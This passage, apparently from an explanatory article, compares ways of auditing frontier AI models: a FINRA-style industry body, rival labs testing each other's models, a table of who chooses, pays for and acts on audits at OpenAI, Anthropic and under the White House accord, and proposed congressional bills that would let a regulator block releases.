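The obvious objection is that rivals would write their own rules. Olson reports that some business leaders and advocates of open models, which anyone can download and modify, fear new regulatory hurdles would give the leading labs too much power. The members might also agree to go easy on one another. Olson cites Meta's "largely toothless" Oversight Board as an example of weak self-regulation in technology.

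FINRA is a better model than this objection suggests, but mainly because of its legal powers. Anyone who wants to sell shares to the American public generally has to belong to it, and it can fine or expel brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. An AI body without similar backing would be more like the chemical industry's code. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore wants Congress to authorise the AI body and give it power to certify evaluators, respond to incidents and enforce standards.

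Musk made a simpler suggestion, that competitors test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Competitors have the skill and the incentive to find faults, so a pass from a rival would be quite convincing, but a fail would be much less so because the rival also gains from delaying the product. Companies might also be reluctant to show their best unreleased models to the people most likely to copy them.

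### Who chooses, who pays and who can say no

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | What the public sees | If the findings are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale's review of OpenAI | OpenAI's new board | OpenAI | Dozens of interviews and over 30,000 documents | OpenAI's summary | The board decides |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site | METR's report, with OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI decides |
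| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Comparable to Anthropic's own risk teams | Evaluators' findings, with limited redactions | Anthropic decides |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Not specified | Not specified | A board committee follows up, with no outside penalty |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposed) | The company, under standard terms | Undecided | Deeper at each level | A standard report, possibly redacted | Depends on insurers, government buyers and regulators |
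| Body like FINRA (proposed) | The body itself | Probably its members | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on the powers Congress gives it |

No existing arrangement lets an outsider stop a company from training or releasing a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants companies to be required to fix the problems when they fail a check, and a way to tell the people affected. Otherwise, she fears, evaluation will become "a checkbox exercise".

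Three bills in Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. In September, OpenAI backed an earlier version, which would have required the leading labs to embed outside evaluators.

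Under such a law, the public would know that someone with the power to block a release had approved it. Even a thorough report from a private auditor can't show that. That approval would reassure people only if they had some faith in the regulator, and most Americans don't. The bills will also be hard to pass. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, so for now the companies will choose their own auditors.
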